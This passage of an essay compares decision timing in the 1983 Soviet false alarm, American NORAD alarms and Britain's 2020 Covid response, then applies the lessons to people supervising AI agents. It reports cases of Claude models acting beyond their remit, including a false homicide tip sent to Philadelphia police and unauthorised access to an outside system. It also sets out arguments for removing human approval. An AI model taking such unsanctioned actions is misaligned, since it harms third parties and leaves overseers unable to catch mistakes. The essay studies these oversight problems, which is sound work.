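Kennedy's advisers had thirteen days in 1962. Soviet officers watching for American missiles in 1983 had about thirty minutes at best, and British ministers in early 2020 had several weeks, while infections with a new virus kept doubling. The main danger was acting too soon on a false warning in 1983 and acting too late in 2020. A planner directing AI tasks could face either danger, and waiting for more evidence protects only against acting too soon.

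### Five missiles on a screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked reports from Soviet early-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites were designed to detect the hot gases of a missile at launch, which could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year.

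The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Forden and his co-authors think sunlight caused the reports. The satellite on duty, the sun and a missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep natural light out of the sensors, but near the autumn equinox that angle let in a great deal.

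Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning of a half-hour flight, so a blank screen during the first 15 minutes was no evidence either way.

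The other two reasons were good. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was one in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. The chance that an alarm meant a real attack would then be only about one in 100. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while most false alarms were that small, the chance would fall to about one in 10,000. The figures are invented, but they show how much Petrov's judgment depended on knowing in advance how unreliable the satellites were and how the United States would probably fight.

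### What stood between the alarm and a launch

Soviet leaders had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. A warning could lead at most to a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate. No missiles would launch until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards a faster response, in which it would fire while an attack was still in progress, but that also required explosions first. The popular account, in which Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, wrongly assumes that Soviet leaders were ready to fire as soon as they received a warning.

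Petrov's bunker also ranked well below the General Staff, with the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces in between. The computer may have alerted the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that General Staff officers were calling him for information. At each level, someone could have noticed that only the satellites had reported an attack.

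Forden and colleagues could not establish exactly who had authority to order a launch at the time. Nobody knows what the senior officers would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and he did not know either. He made the right decision under great pressure, but he was one of several safeguards.

Petrov's superiors investigated him afterwards. He believed they wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the satellites had gone into service with flaws. Planners who treat someone this way for catching a false alarm give the next person a reason to stay quiet. The engineers responded better, and the following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in a different orbit. It viewed the American missile fields from another angle, so sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

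### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

The United States also had a long history of false alarms. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars and passed warnings to the bomber force and the Pentagon. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

| Date | What the warning showed | Apparent cause | Response |
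|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile from a submarine off Oregon | False detection by an Air Force warning system | Officials conferred by telephone |
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet attack | Software for simulating an attack sent data to the live displays | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| 28 May 1980 | Details still secret | Unknown | A minor alert |
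| 3 and 6 June 1980 | On 3 June, 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines | A 46-cent chip put 2s where there should have been 0s | Bomber crews started their engines |

Officials had only minutes to decide. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the White House military assistant William Odom recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" before the missile from Oregon struck. In another of these alarms, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report an attack, soon put at 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation before calling the president, and the correction reached him with about a minute to spare. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this alarm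 to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

The November alarm would have passed Petrov's main test, because the software depicted the kind of all-out attack he expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that officers identified it as false because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made them sceptical from the start, and because the radar sites reported no missiles. Asking whether a warning is plausible can expose a random fault, but planners need a separate source of data to expose one that copies a realistic scenario.

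### What near-accidents show

After the alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that there could be more, but he was sure that "human safeguards", meaning people reading the data, would prevent any irreversible action. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that defence officials avoided learning this by blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator. Sagan regarded the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems produce however hard people try to prevent them.

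He also argued that the same faults could have had worse results in other circumstances. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute, commanders might have launched their bombers. His argument is that a crisis can weaken several checks at once. Suppose three people check each alarm independently. If each misses one false alarm in ten in quiet times, one in a thousand gets past all three. If a crisis makes each of them miss half, one in eight gets past.

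Brown could reply that people caught all five false alarms, but five is a small sample. Safeguards with only a 75% chance of stopping each alarm would still stop all five about 24% of the time.

How long people can wait also depends on policy. In the late 1970s, American war plans added an option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was real. Soviet forces in 1983 were better able to wait because their plans did not require them to fire before the first explosion.

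### Britain prepared for a different disease

British officials had far more time in 2020, and they had a plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in 2024, examined the country's preparations for a pandemic. According to the BBC, it found that the government had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic, a mild disease whose spread nobody could stop. The Inquiry also found that groupthink had often weakened the expert advice behind the plan. Advisers had too little freedom to disagree, and too few outsiders challenged them. Ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not question it enough.

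The second major report, published in November 2025, covers the decisions themselves. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's panel of outside and official experts, first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. All four UK governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of people would catch the virus. In her statement *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month".

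| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 March | SAGE sees "no scientific grounds" to move away from containing the virus, but supports home isolation within one to two weeks |
| 11 March | Officials' deadline for ministers to decide on isolation |
| 12 March | Containment has failed |
| 13 March | It is clear that there are several times more cases than officials had estimated |
| 16 March | The government advises people to isolate if ill, quarantine their households and avoid social contact |
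| 23 March | The prime minister, Boris Johnson, orders the first national lockdown |

The shortage of tests did much harm because officials could not see how far the virus had spread. It also made the delay longer than it seemed. If cases double every three days and officials count only a fifth of them, their count equals the true number from about a week earlier.

They also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five or six days, though the true figure was probably nearer three. The blog julesandjames (2023) argues that correcting this estimate would have led to an abrupt change in policy. It disputes the evidence of Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, that SAGE called for strict and urgent action from 16 March and ministers then waited a week. If the blog is right, the scientists share more of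 the responsibility for the delay.

### Scientists advised and ministers decided

Formally, the roles were clear. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, describes SAGE as a source of scientific consensus that does not make policy. Ministers were supposed to set the country's aims and weigh the science against other considerations.

In practice, each side left part of its work to the other. Ministers said they were "following the science" but did not tell SAGE clearly what they wanted to achieve, so the scientists had to guess which policies ministers would consider. According to an extract from the Inquiry's report in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE's members did not believe a lockdown would be acceptable, so they did not model one until mid-March. The advice ministers received therefore left out a lockdown, although they had never rejected one.

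In the paper that set the deadline of 11 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has published, officials predicted that three isolation measures, taken "at the right times", would reduce deaths by 35–50% and peak demand for hospital beds by 50–70%. According to the BBC, Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. Timing restrictions that precisely requires accurate and recent data, which Britain did not have.

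The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had another reason to wait. The BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, quotes the Inquiry's finding that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to give up containment. He preferred to wait until the World Health Organization had accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry judged this wrong, given how widely the virus was already spreading. Waiting for the WHO tied Britain's timing to an announcement that had little to do with the number of cases in the country.

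The division of labour had other gaps. Economists gave ministers little substantive modelling of what restrictions would cost, and the Cabinet was often left out of decisions. In *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the Institute for Government, a research organisation, also criticises the later Covid Taskforce for being closed to outside voices, so that decisions became law with little challenge.

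These mistakes are easier to see afterwards, and Hallett accepts that ministers faced extreme pressure and had little data at first. That defence is weaker for the decisions made that autumn, because by then scientists understood the virus better, testing had improved and advisers had predicted a second wave. England still relied on weak restrictions until a second lockdown in November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten its restrictions, but did not start a two-week "firebreak" lockdown until 23 October. Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks and avoided a national lockdown in the autumn.

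### What did one week cost?

If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by

2^(*t*/*d*)

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Every 5 days | Every 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 7 days | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 14 days | 25.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

An adviser who believed cases were doubling every six days would expect a week's delay to slightly more than double them. If cases were actually doubling every three days, the same delay would multiply them by five.

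Deaths would not necessarily grow in the same proportion. The Inquiry relied on a model by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, which estimated that acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 out of roughly 48,000. In the model, the delay therefore roughly doubled deaths. This is less than the fivefold figure, probably in part because some infections had already happened and some people had become careful before the government told them to.

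In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, objected that the Inquiry had overstated the certainty of the estimate by saying that modelling had "established" the reduction (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The summary had also misdescribed the comparison. Ferguson confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths are not the effect of the lockdown's date alone. The Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" had been too definitive, but maintained that the finding on timing stood because it rested on all the evidence and not only on the model (Connah, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

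Some critics reject more than the wording. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact. UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored published research on how lockdowns affected deaths. One meta-analysis on the subject, by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, estimated that the lockdowns of spring 2020 reduced deaths by only about 3% compared with a policy of recommendations alone. Other researchers dispute how it chose and weighted studies. Even if the estimate is right, an early response could still help, because voluntary measures also slow an epidemic, and they too work better when there are fewer cases.

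In allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, an Inquiry witness writes that most witnesses thought the lockdown should have come a week earlier, while the health minister of the time said three weeks. Surprisingly few discussed how Britain could have managed without one. Hallett thinks that if the measures of 16 March had started sooner, the government would have had time to see whether they were working, and the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She thinks the government had no choice by 23 March only because it had failed to act earlier. Kennedy had begun with a blockade and kept the air strike in reserve. By waiting, the British government lost the chance to test its milder measures before imposing a lockdown.

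### Why people underestimate doubling

Doubling is hard to judge by intuition, as the famines in Dörner's Tanaland suggested. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rapidly rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth made the error worse. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

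Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans in March 2020 tended to think that coronavirus cases grew by a constant amount each day. Those instructed on how to avoid this mistake made higher estimates and supported social distancing more. It is unclear whether such a short exercise would have a lasting effect, or any effect on officials who already understand exponential growth.

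How advisers present the figures also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) described the same epidemic to people in different ways. Most people drastically underestimated how many cases a restriction would prevent. Their errors were smaller when they were given the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate. When they were asked how much time the restriction would gain, the typical answer was correct. An adviser could therefore tell ministers "Hospitals will be full in 15 days, or in 40 with these measures", and put the percentages in an appendix.

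A planner directing AI tasks should calculate growth from the doubling time rather than trust an impression of a graph. The calculation takes seconds, and getting the doubling time right matters more.

### How threat and haste affect decisions

A short deadline can also change how people think, and so can a threat without a deadline. In an experiment by Giora Keinan (1987), 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit. Those who expected painful electric shocks more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked at the options in a less orderly way. Students who searched less systematically also made more mistakes.

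Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton (1981) proposed that the same thing happens to organisations. In their theory of *threat rigidity*, a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates control at the top and falls back on what it already knows how to do. Britain's response fits the theory in some ways, since a small group made decisions in place of the Cabinet and officials kept to a plan designed for influenza. But the Inquiry also describes a "toxic and chaotic culture" in Downing Street, which could have had similar effects without any threat.

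The evidence for governments is mixed. In Schafer and Crichlow's study of foreign policy decisions, how a group was organised mattered much more than stress or time pressure. Perhaps a well-run group can make up for its members' narrower thinking, for example by assigning someone to list the options.

Time limits have somewhat different effects from threats. In 1981, Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles. Those with the least time preferred safer gambles and spent more of their time looking at what they could lose. That tendency is little help in a crisis where every option could end in disaster, because the choice then depends on which disaster people think about first.

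People can make good decisions in a hurry. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson (1988) found that people with only 15 seconds to choose worked faster, ignored less important information and compared the options on the features that mattered most. Computer simulations in the same study showed that simple shortcuts of this kind could do better than a thorough method that ran out of time. Petrov's question about the number of missiles was a good shortcut for his situation. A planner who expects to have only minutes can choose such questions in advance, but should also work out when they would lead to the wrong answer.

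### When is waiting safe?

Whether to wait depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *A* the harm from acting if it is not real, *L* the extra harm from waiting if it is real, and *r* the chance that evidence arriving during the wait will expose a false alarm. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that this evidence never makes people dismiss a real threat.

Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*A*, because the planner suffers the delay if the threat is real and may still act wrongly if it is not. Waiting is better when

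*p*/(1 − *p*) < *rA*/*L*

The planner should therefore be more willing to wait when a mistaken action would do great harm, delay would do little, and useful evidence is coming. Waiting is safest when the action cannot be undone, which makes *A* large, and the harm grows slowly, which makes *L* small.

Soviet leaders in 1983 were in that position. A mistaken launch would have been catastrophic, while a short delay would have done them relatively little harm, since they expected to retaliate with the forces that survived. If the mistake was a thousand times worse than the delay, and the radars had a 90% chance of exposing a false alarm, they should have waited unless they were at least 99.9% sure of an attack.

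The balance was different in Britain. For an epidemic, the extra harm is roughly

*L* = *H*(2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

where *H* is the harm if people act now. With cases doubling every three days, a week's wait adds about 4*H*. Suppose an unnecessary week of strict restrictions would do as much harm as *H*, and a week of extra data had an even chance of exposing a false alarm. The government should then act at once if it thinks the chance of a serious epidemic is above 11%. For a milder measure that costs a fifth as much and prevents half of the added harm, the threshold falls to about 5%. These are invented figures too, and putting school closures and deaths on one scale is much harder than the formula suggests. But ministers had been warned of a disaster far more probable than either threshold by early March, if not before.

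| | Action that people can undo | Action that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm grows slowly** | Try it and watch the results | Wait and collect evidence |
| **Harm grows quickly** | Act early and review often | First take a smaller step that slows the harm |

The way the harm from delay grows matters as well as its speed. In an epidemic, each day of delay does more harm than the last, so every postponement needs a reason. A missile attack has a fixed deadline, and waiting does little harm until just before it. Someone facing a missile warning should therefore use nearly all the time available, as Brzezinski did.

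Our vaccine team would face both kinds of decision. If a cluster of side effects appears in the first month, the team should probably pause the campaign early, because it can start again two days later. Licensing the vaccine is different, because nobody can take back an injection. The team can wait for the full trial results if the virus is spreading slowly, but the choice is much harder if cases are doubling every three days. It could then recommend temporary restrictions to slow the spread while it waits, or offer the vaccine first to a few thousand of the people most at risk.

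Planners can also gain time before a crisis starts. The Soviet Union had done so by building forces that could survive an attack, and later by adding a second view of the missile fields. Britain could have gained time with more testing, which would have shown the epidemic's true size sooner, and with a detailed plan for imposing and lifting a lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, none of the four governments had a strategy for ending the lockdown when they imposed it.

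## People directing teams of AI agents in 2026

In 2020, British ministers fell behind the epidemic because infections doubled while they deliberated. Deliberation can also take up most of a programme's schedule when AI works fast. Companies and researchers now direct large numbers of *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, so there is direct evidence on how well people keep up. Most of this evidence comes from software, where people can usually undo a mistake.

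### Forty tasks in a row

Suppose a programme has forty tasks, each of which depends on the one before. People need two days to understand each result and choose the next task, and the AI needs five days to do each task. The programme takes 40 × (2 + 5), or 280 days. If a better AI does each task in an hour, the programme still takes about 82 days.

| AI work per task | Time for forty tasks | Share spent on decisions |
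|---|---|---|
| Five days | 280 days | 29% |
| One day | 120 days | 67% |
| One hour | 82 days | 98% |
| No time at all | 80 days | 100% |

The AI has become 120 times faster, but the programme as a whole has become only 3.4 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would save less than two more days, while cutting the time for each decision from two days to one would save forty days.

### How many agents can one person direct?

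Robotics researchers studied a similar limit two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), introduced *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can direct at once. If each robot works unattended for a time *N* and then needs a person's attention for a time *A*,

fan-out = *N*/*A* + 1

If each agent works for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, one supervisor can direct six agents, a fan-out of six. While the supervisor deals with one agent, the other five keep working.

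Fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct at once, falls when agents do the same tasks faster. If the agent needs five minutes instead of 50, fan-out drops to 1.5, and the supervisor still gets through only six tasks an hour. In the forty-task programme, fan-out would fall from 3.5 to about 1.02. Faster agents let one person direct more of them only if that person gives them longer tasks or spends less time on each result.

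The formula also makes supervision look easier than it is. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divided attention time into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Giving the command took little of the time. More robots lengthen the first two parts, so *A* grows with the size of the team. People also stepped in early because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems.

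An agent may have to wait before anyone attends to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, *W*, to the formula:

fan-out = *N*/(*A* + *W*) + 1

If the agents in the first example each wait 15 minutes for attention, fan-out falls from six to three. In a simulation of military drones, waiting reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice that a drone needed them. Capacity fell by 36% even when the drones were automated enough that operators only had to handle exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance became much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

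These experiments used vehicles, and a planner may need far longer to absorb an agent's report on a scientific question than a drone's position. The drone figures are therefore a better guide to what goes wrong than to how many AI agents a planner can handle.

### When parallel work helps

Parallel work can shorten a programme only if some tasks do not depend on each other. Suppose the forty tasks fall into five stages of eight independent tasks each. A single team that spends two days deciding on each result, one after another, still needs 80 days. Eight teams working at once could finish in about ten days, but they would have to coordinate their choices.

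A single team could also finish in about ten days if one decision covered all eight tasks in a stage. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) makes the same point about robot swarms, where sending one command to many robots reduces the attention each needs.

OpenAI used this approach on a far larger scale for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours. Together they did about a century of continuous work. A single supervisor would have needed about 167 hours to give each agent one minute of attention, almost twice as long as the run itself.

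People didn't need to supervise each step because they had set the goal beforehand and a computer could check the proof. A failed attempt wasted computing time but harmed nobody.

People may still have provided some of the direction. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

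### Reviewing twice as much code

Most work has no automatic proof-checker, so people have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. They reached the target in the tenth month.

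The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table applies He and colleagues' approximate percentages to a team that used to make 100 changes a month.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
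| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI tools filled part of the gap, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Even so, the share of changes later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but not against slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. Perhaps much of the old review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught enough of the errors. A company can test this in software with little risk because it can reverse a bad change, but a planner cannot use the same test for an irreversible step.

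Other evidence suggests that people who run many agents get less human review of their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of changes with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. But in early 2024, before the agents existed, the same people had such a review for only about half of their changes, so their habits explain part of the difference.

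In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues report that 61% of agent-written changes in popular public projects had no recorded review. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. People may have read some changes without commenting, so the true rate of human review could be higher.

Reviewers increasingly use AI to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But 89% had to check whether the AI's comments were valid. Christiano had objected that genies would need people to direct the advisers as well as the work, and these developers already do some of that extra work.

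### From code to finished software

Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared AI users with similar developers and measured *commits*, the changes that developers save. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that people guide as they work, and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the increase in commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

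Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily AI effort can replace human effort, at 0.25. A value this low means that each is of little use without the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. The equal weights are chosen for illustration. Doubling the AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

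The result should worry planners who measure progress by the number of tasks their agents complete. Misjudging how much AI speeds up each task can already throw off a schedule, and here most of even a real speedup was lost before the software reached users. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four online stores but no increase in total use. That may have little to do with the developers, since people have limited time for new apps.

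### Choosing what to work on

If agents can do almost any task quickly, choosing the right task matters more. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people make such choices. They had an AI write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each question, four of the researchers scored the three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

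Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement reached 68% only in comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

For their test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77%, based on how often the same proposal scored higher when they picked one other researcher's score for each proposal at random. A more direct comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

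Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so these figures measure only agreement. They also come from unusually clear cases. A planner choosing between two plausible next steps will often face the harder comparisons, on which experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on the 92 pairs 60% of the time, so handing the decision to an AI would not have solved the problem.

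Each researcher spent about half an hour judging each set of three proposals, including discussion. With four researchers, one choice took about two hours of expert labour, and forty would take about eighty. That is feasible, but more of the same discussion may not help much if the experts still disagree at the end.

Because AI work is cheap, a planner who is unsure which of two tasks to choose can order both and compare the results. This only partly solves the problem, and it works best when the results are measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures of AI models that public tests can measure, such as deception. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained.

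People still have to choose what to measure. The software company in He and colleagues' study chose to count pull requests. It doubled the number of pull requests without finding out how much the additional code was worth.

### How long mistakes go unnoticed

A planner can correct a mistake only after someone notices it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken, with minimal real-world effect. In one case, Philadelphia police received on 18 July a false tip about an unsolved murder (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

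The gap was 81 days, about as long as the forty-task programme takes with fast AI. If a mistake in the first task stayed hidden that long, the planner would learn of it around when the last task ended, after making 39 more decisions that might have depended on it.

Another incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026, during a test that people had set up incorrectly. The company discovered it in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions had missed the relevant set.

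Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents as serious. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Only an AI could review so many, but a model may overlook the same things in another model's transcripts as in its own.

The delays might be shorter in a programme where people read every result before ordering the next task. Even then, they would see only what the agent reported, which may leave out unintended actions. A planner needs someone to examine the record of what each agent did, preferably before the next task builds on its work.

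### Gwern's case against human approval

If people are the slowest part of the work, their employers have a reason to remove them. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* gives people information and leaves them to act, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. Gwern argues that competition will favour agents even if most people prefer tools.

The first part of the argument is that keeping a person involved limits a system's speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. If the AI needed five days for each task in the forty-task programme, removing people would cut the total from 280 days to 200. If it needed one hour per task, removing them would cut the total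 from 82 days to less than two, making the programme 49 times faster.

Gwern also doubts that human approval would remain a real check. The more people trust a tool, the less they examine its answers, and a summary may leave out the one drawback that matters to them. In chess contests that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, people won by choosing well among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, they increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes.

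Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiment to run next. A trial that adapts to its own results can often finish with far fewer participants than usual. An AI that needs a person's permission for each adjustment loses much of this advantage.

The argument is strongest where speed matters and success is easy to measure, as in trading or chess. A chess program plays for a fixed goal under known rules and can practise millions of times. Choosing research directions has none of these features, and the people in the TASTE study still outperformed the models at it in August 2026. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

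In Yudkowsky's scenario, the planner has at most two years before others catch up, though a planner with no close rival could take longer. An 82-day programme would easily fit in that time, but one with 400 such tasks would take more than two years, nearly all of it spent making decisions.

### Approving goals and budgets

The main reply to Gwern is that people do not have to approve every step. They can approve a goal, a budget and a list of permitted actions, then let the agents work until they reach the goal or spend the budget. The table compares three ways to run the forty-task programme if each approval takes two days and each task takes the AI an hour.

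| What people approve | Approvals | Total time | Longest stretch of AI work between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 40 | 82 days | 1 hour |
| A goal and budget for every eight tasks | 5 | 12 days | 8 hours |
| One goal and budget for all forty | 1 | 4 days | 40 hours |

Approving larger blocks of work may take longer, which would reduce the saving. If each group of eight tasks needed four days of thought instead of two, the programme would take about 22 days, still far less than 82.

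Approving every task gives people the most chances to stop a mistake, but it takes the most time, and tired reviewers may approve without reading. Approving tasks in groups of eight lets up to seven later tasks build on an error before anyone checks the work. Approving only the overall goal is reasonable when people can check the final result reliably and a failure does no harm, as with the Navier–Stokes proof.

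A budget limits waste better than it limits harm. An agent can send a false tip to the police at almost no cost, so no realistic budget would prevent that. People therefore also have to decide which websites, accounts and machines the agents can reach.

Some agents already combine independent work with occasional approval. *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI model that can ask a question while continuing work that does not depend on the answer. It makes reasonable assumptions about routine matters but waits for a person on consequential decisions. This reduces agents' idle time, but the AI judges which decisions are consequential, so a person may never learn about a decision it classed as routine.

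People can also check how the agents work instead of checking every result. *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws this distinction for AI systems that do safety research. If people closely examine a random fifth of the tasks, they have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching a recurring fault that affects ten tasks, but only a 20% chance of catching an error that happens once. Random checks therefore help people decide how far to trust an agent, but they offer little protection against a single catastrophic error.

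If three of the forty tasks were irreversible, a planner could approve each of them separately and the rest in five groups. The eight approvals would take 16 days, and the whole programme about 18. But the planner would have to recognise the three irreversible tasks in advance, and an action as ordinary as filling in an online form may not look irreversible.

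## AI advice to forecasters and crisis teams

Planners can also use AI to help them decide. An AI could predict where each option will lead, criticise weak plans and rehearse a crisis. That might make up for some human weaknesses, such as overconfidence and slow deliberation. The benefit depends on how good the advice is and how people use it.

### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

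ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. The institute asks people and AI systems to estimate the probability of future events and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that a model cannot have learned these outcomes in training, because the events haven't happened when it makes its forecast.

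Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from published figures such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed clashes. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Many of these are about one-off events, so they are closer to what a planner would ask.

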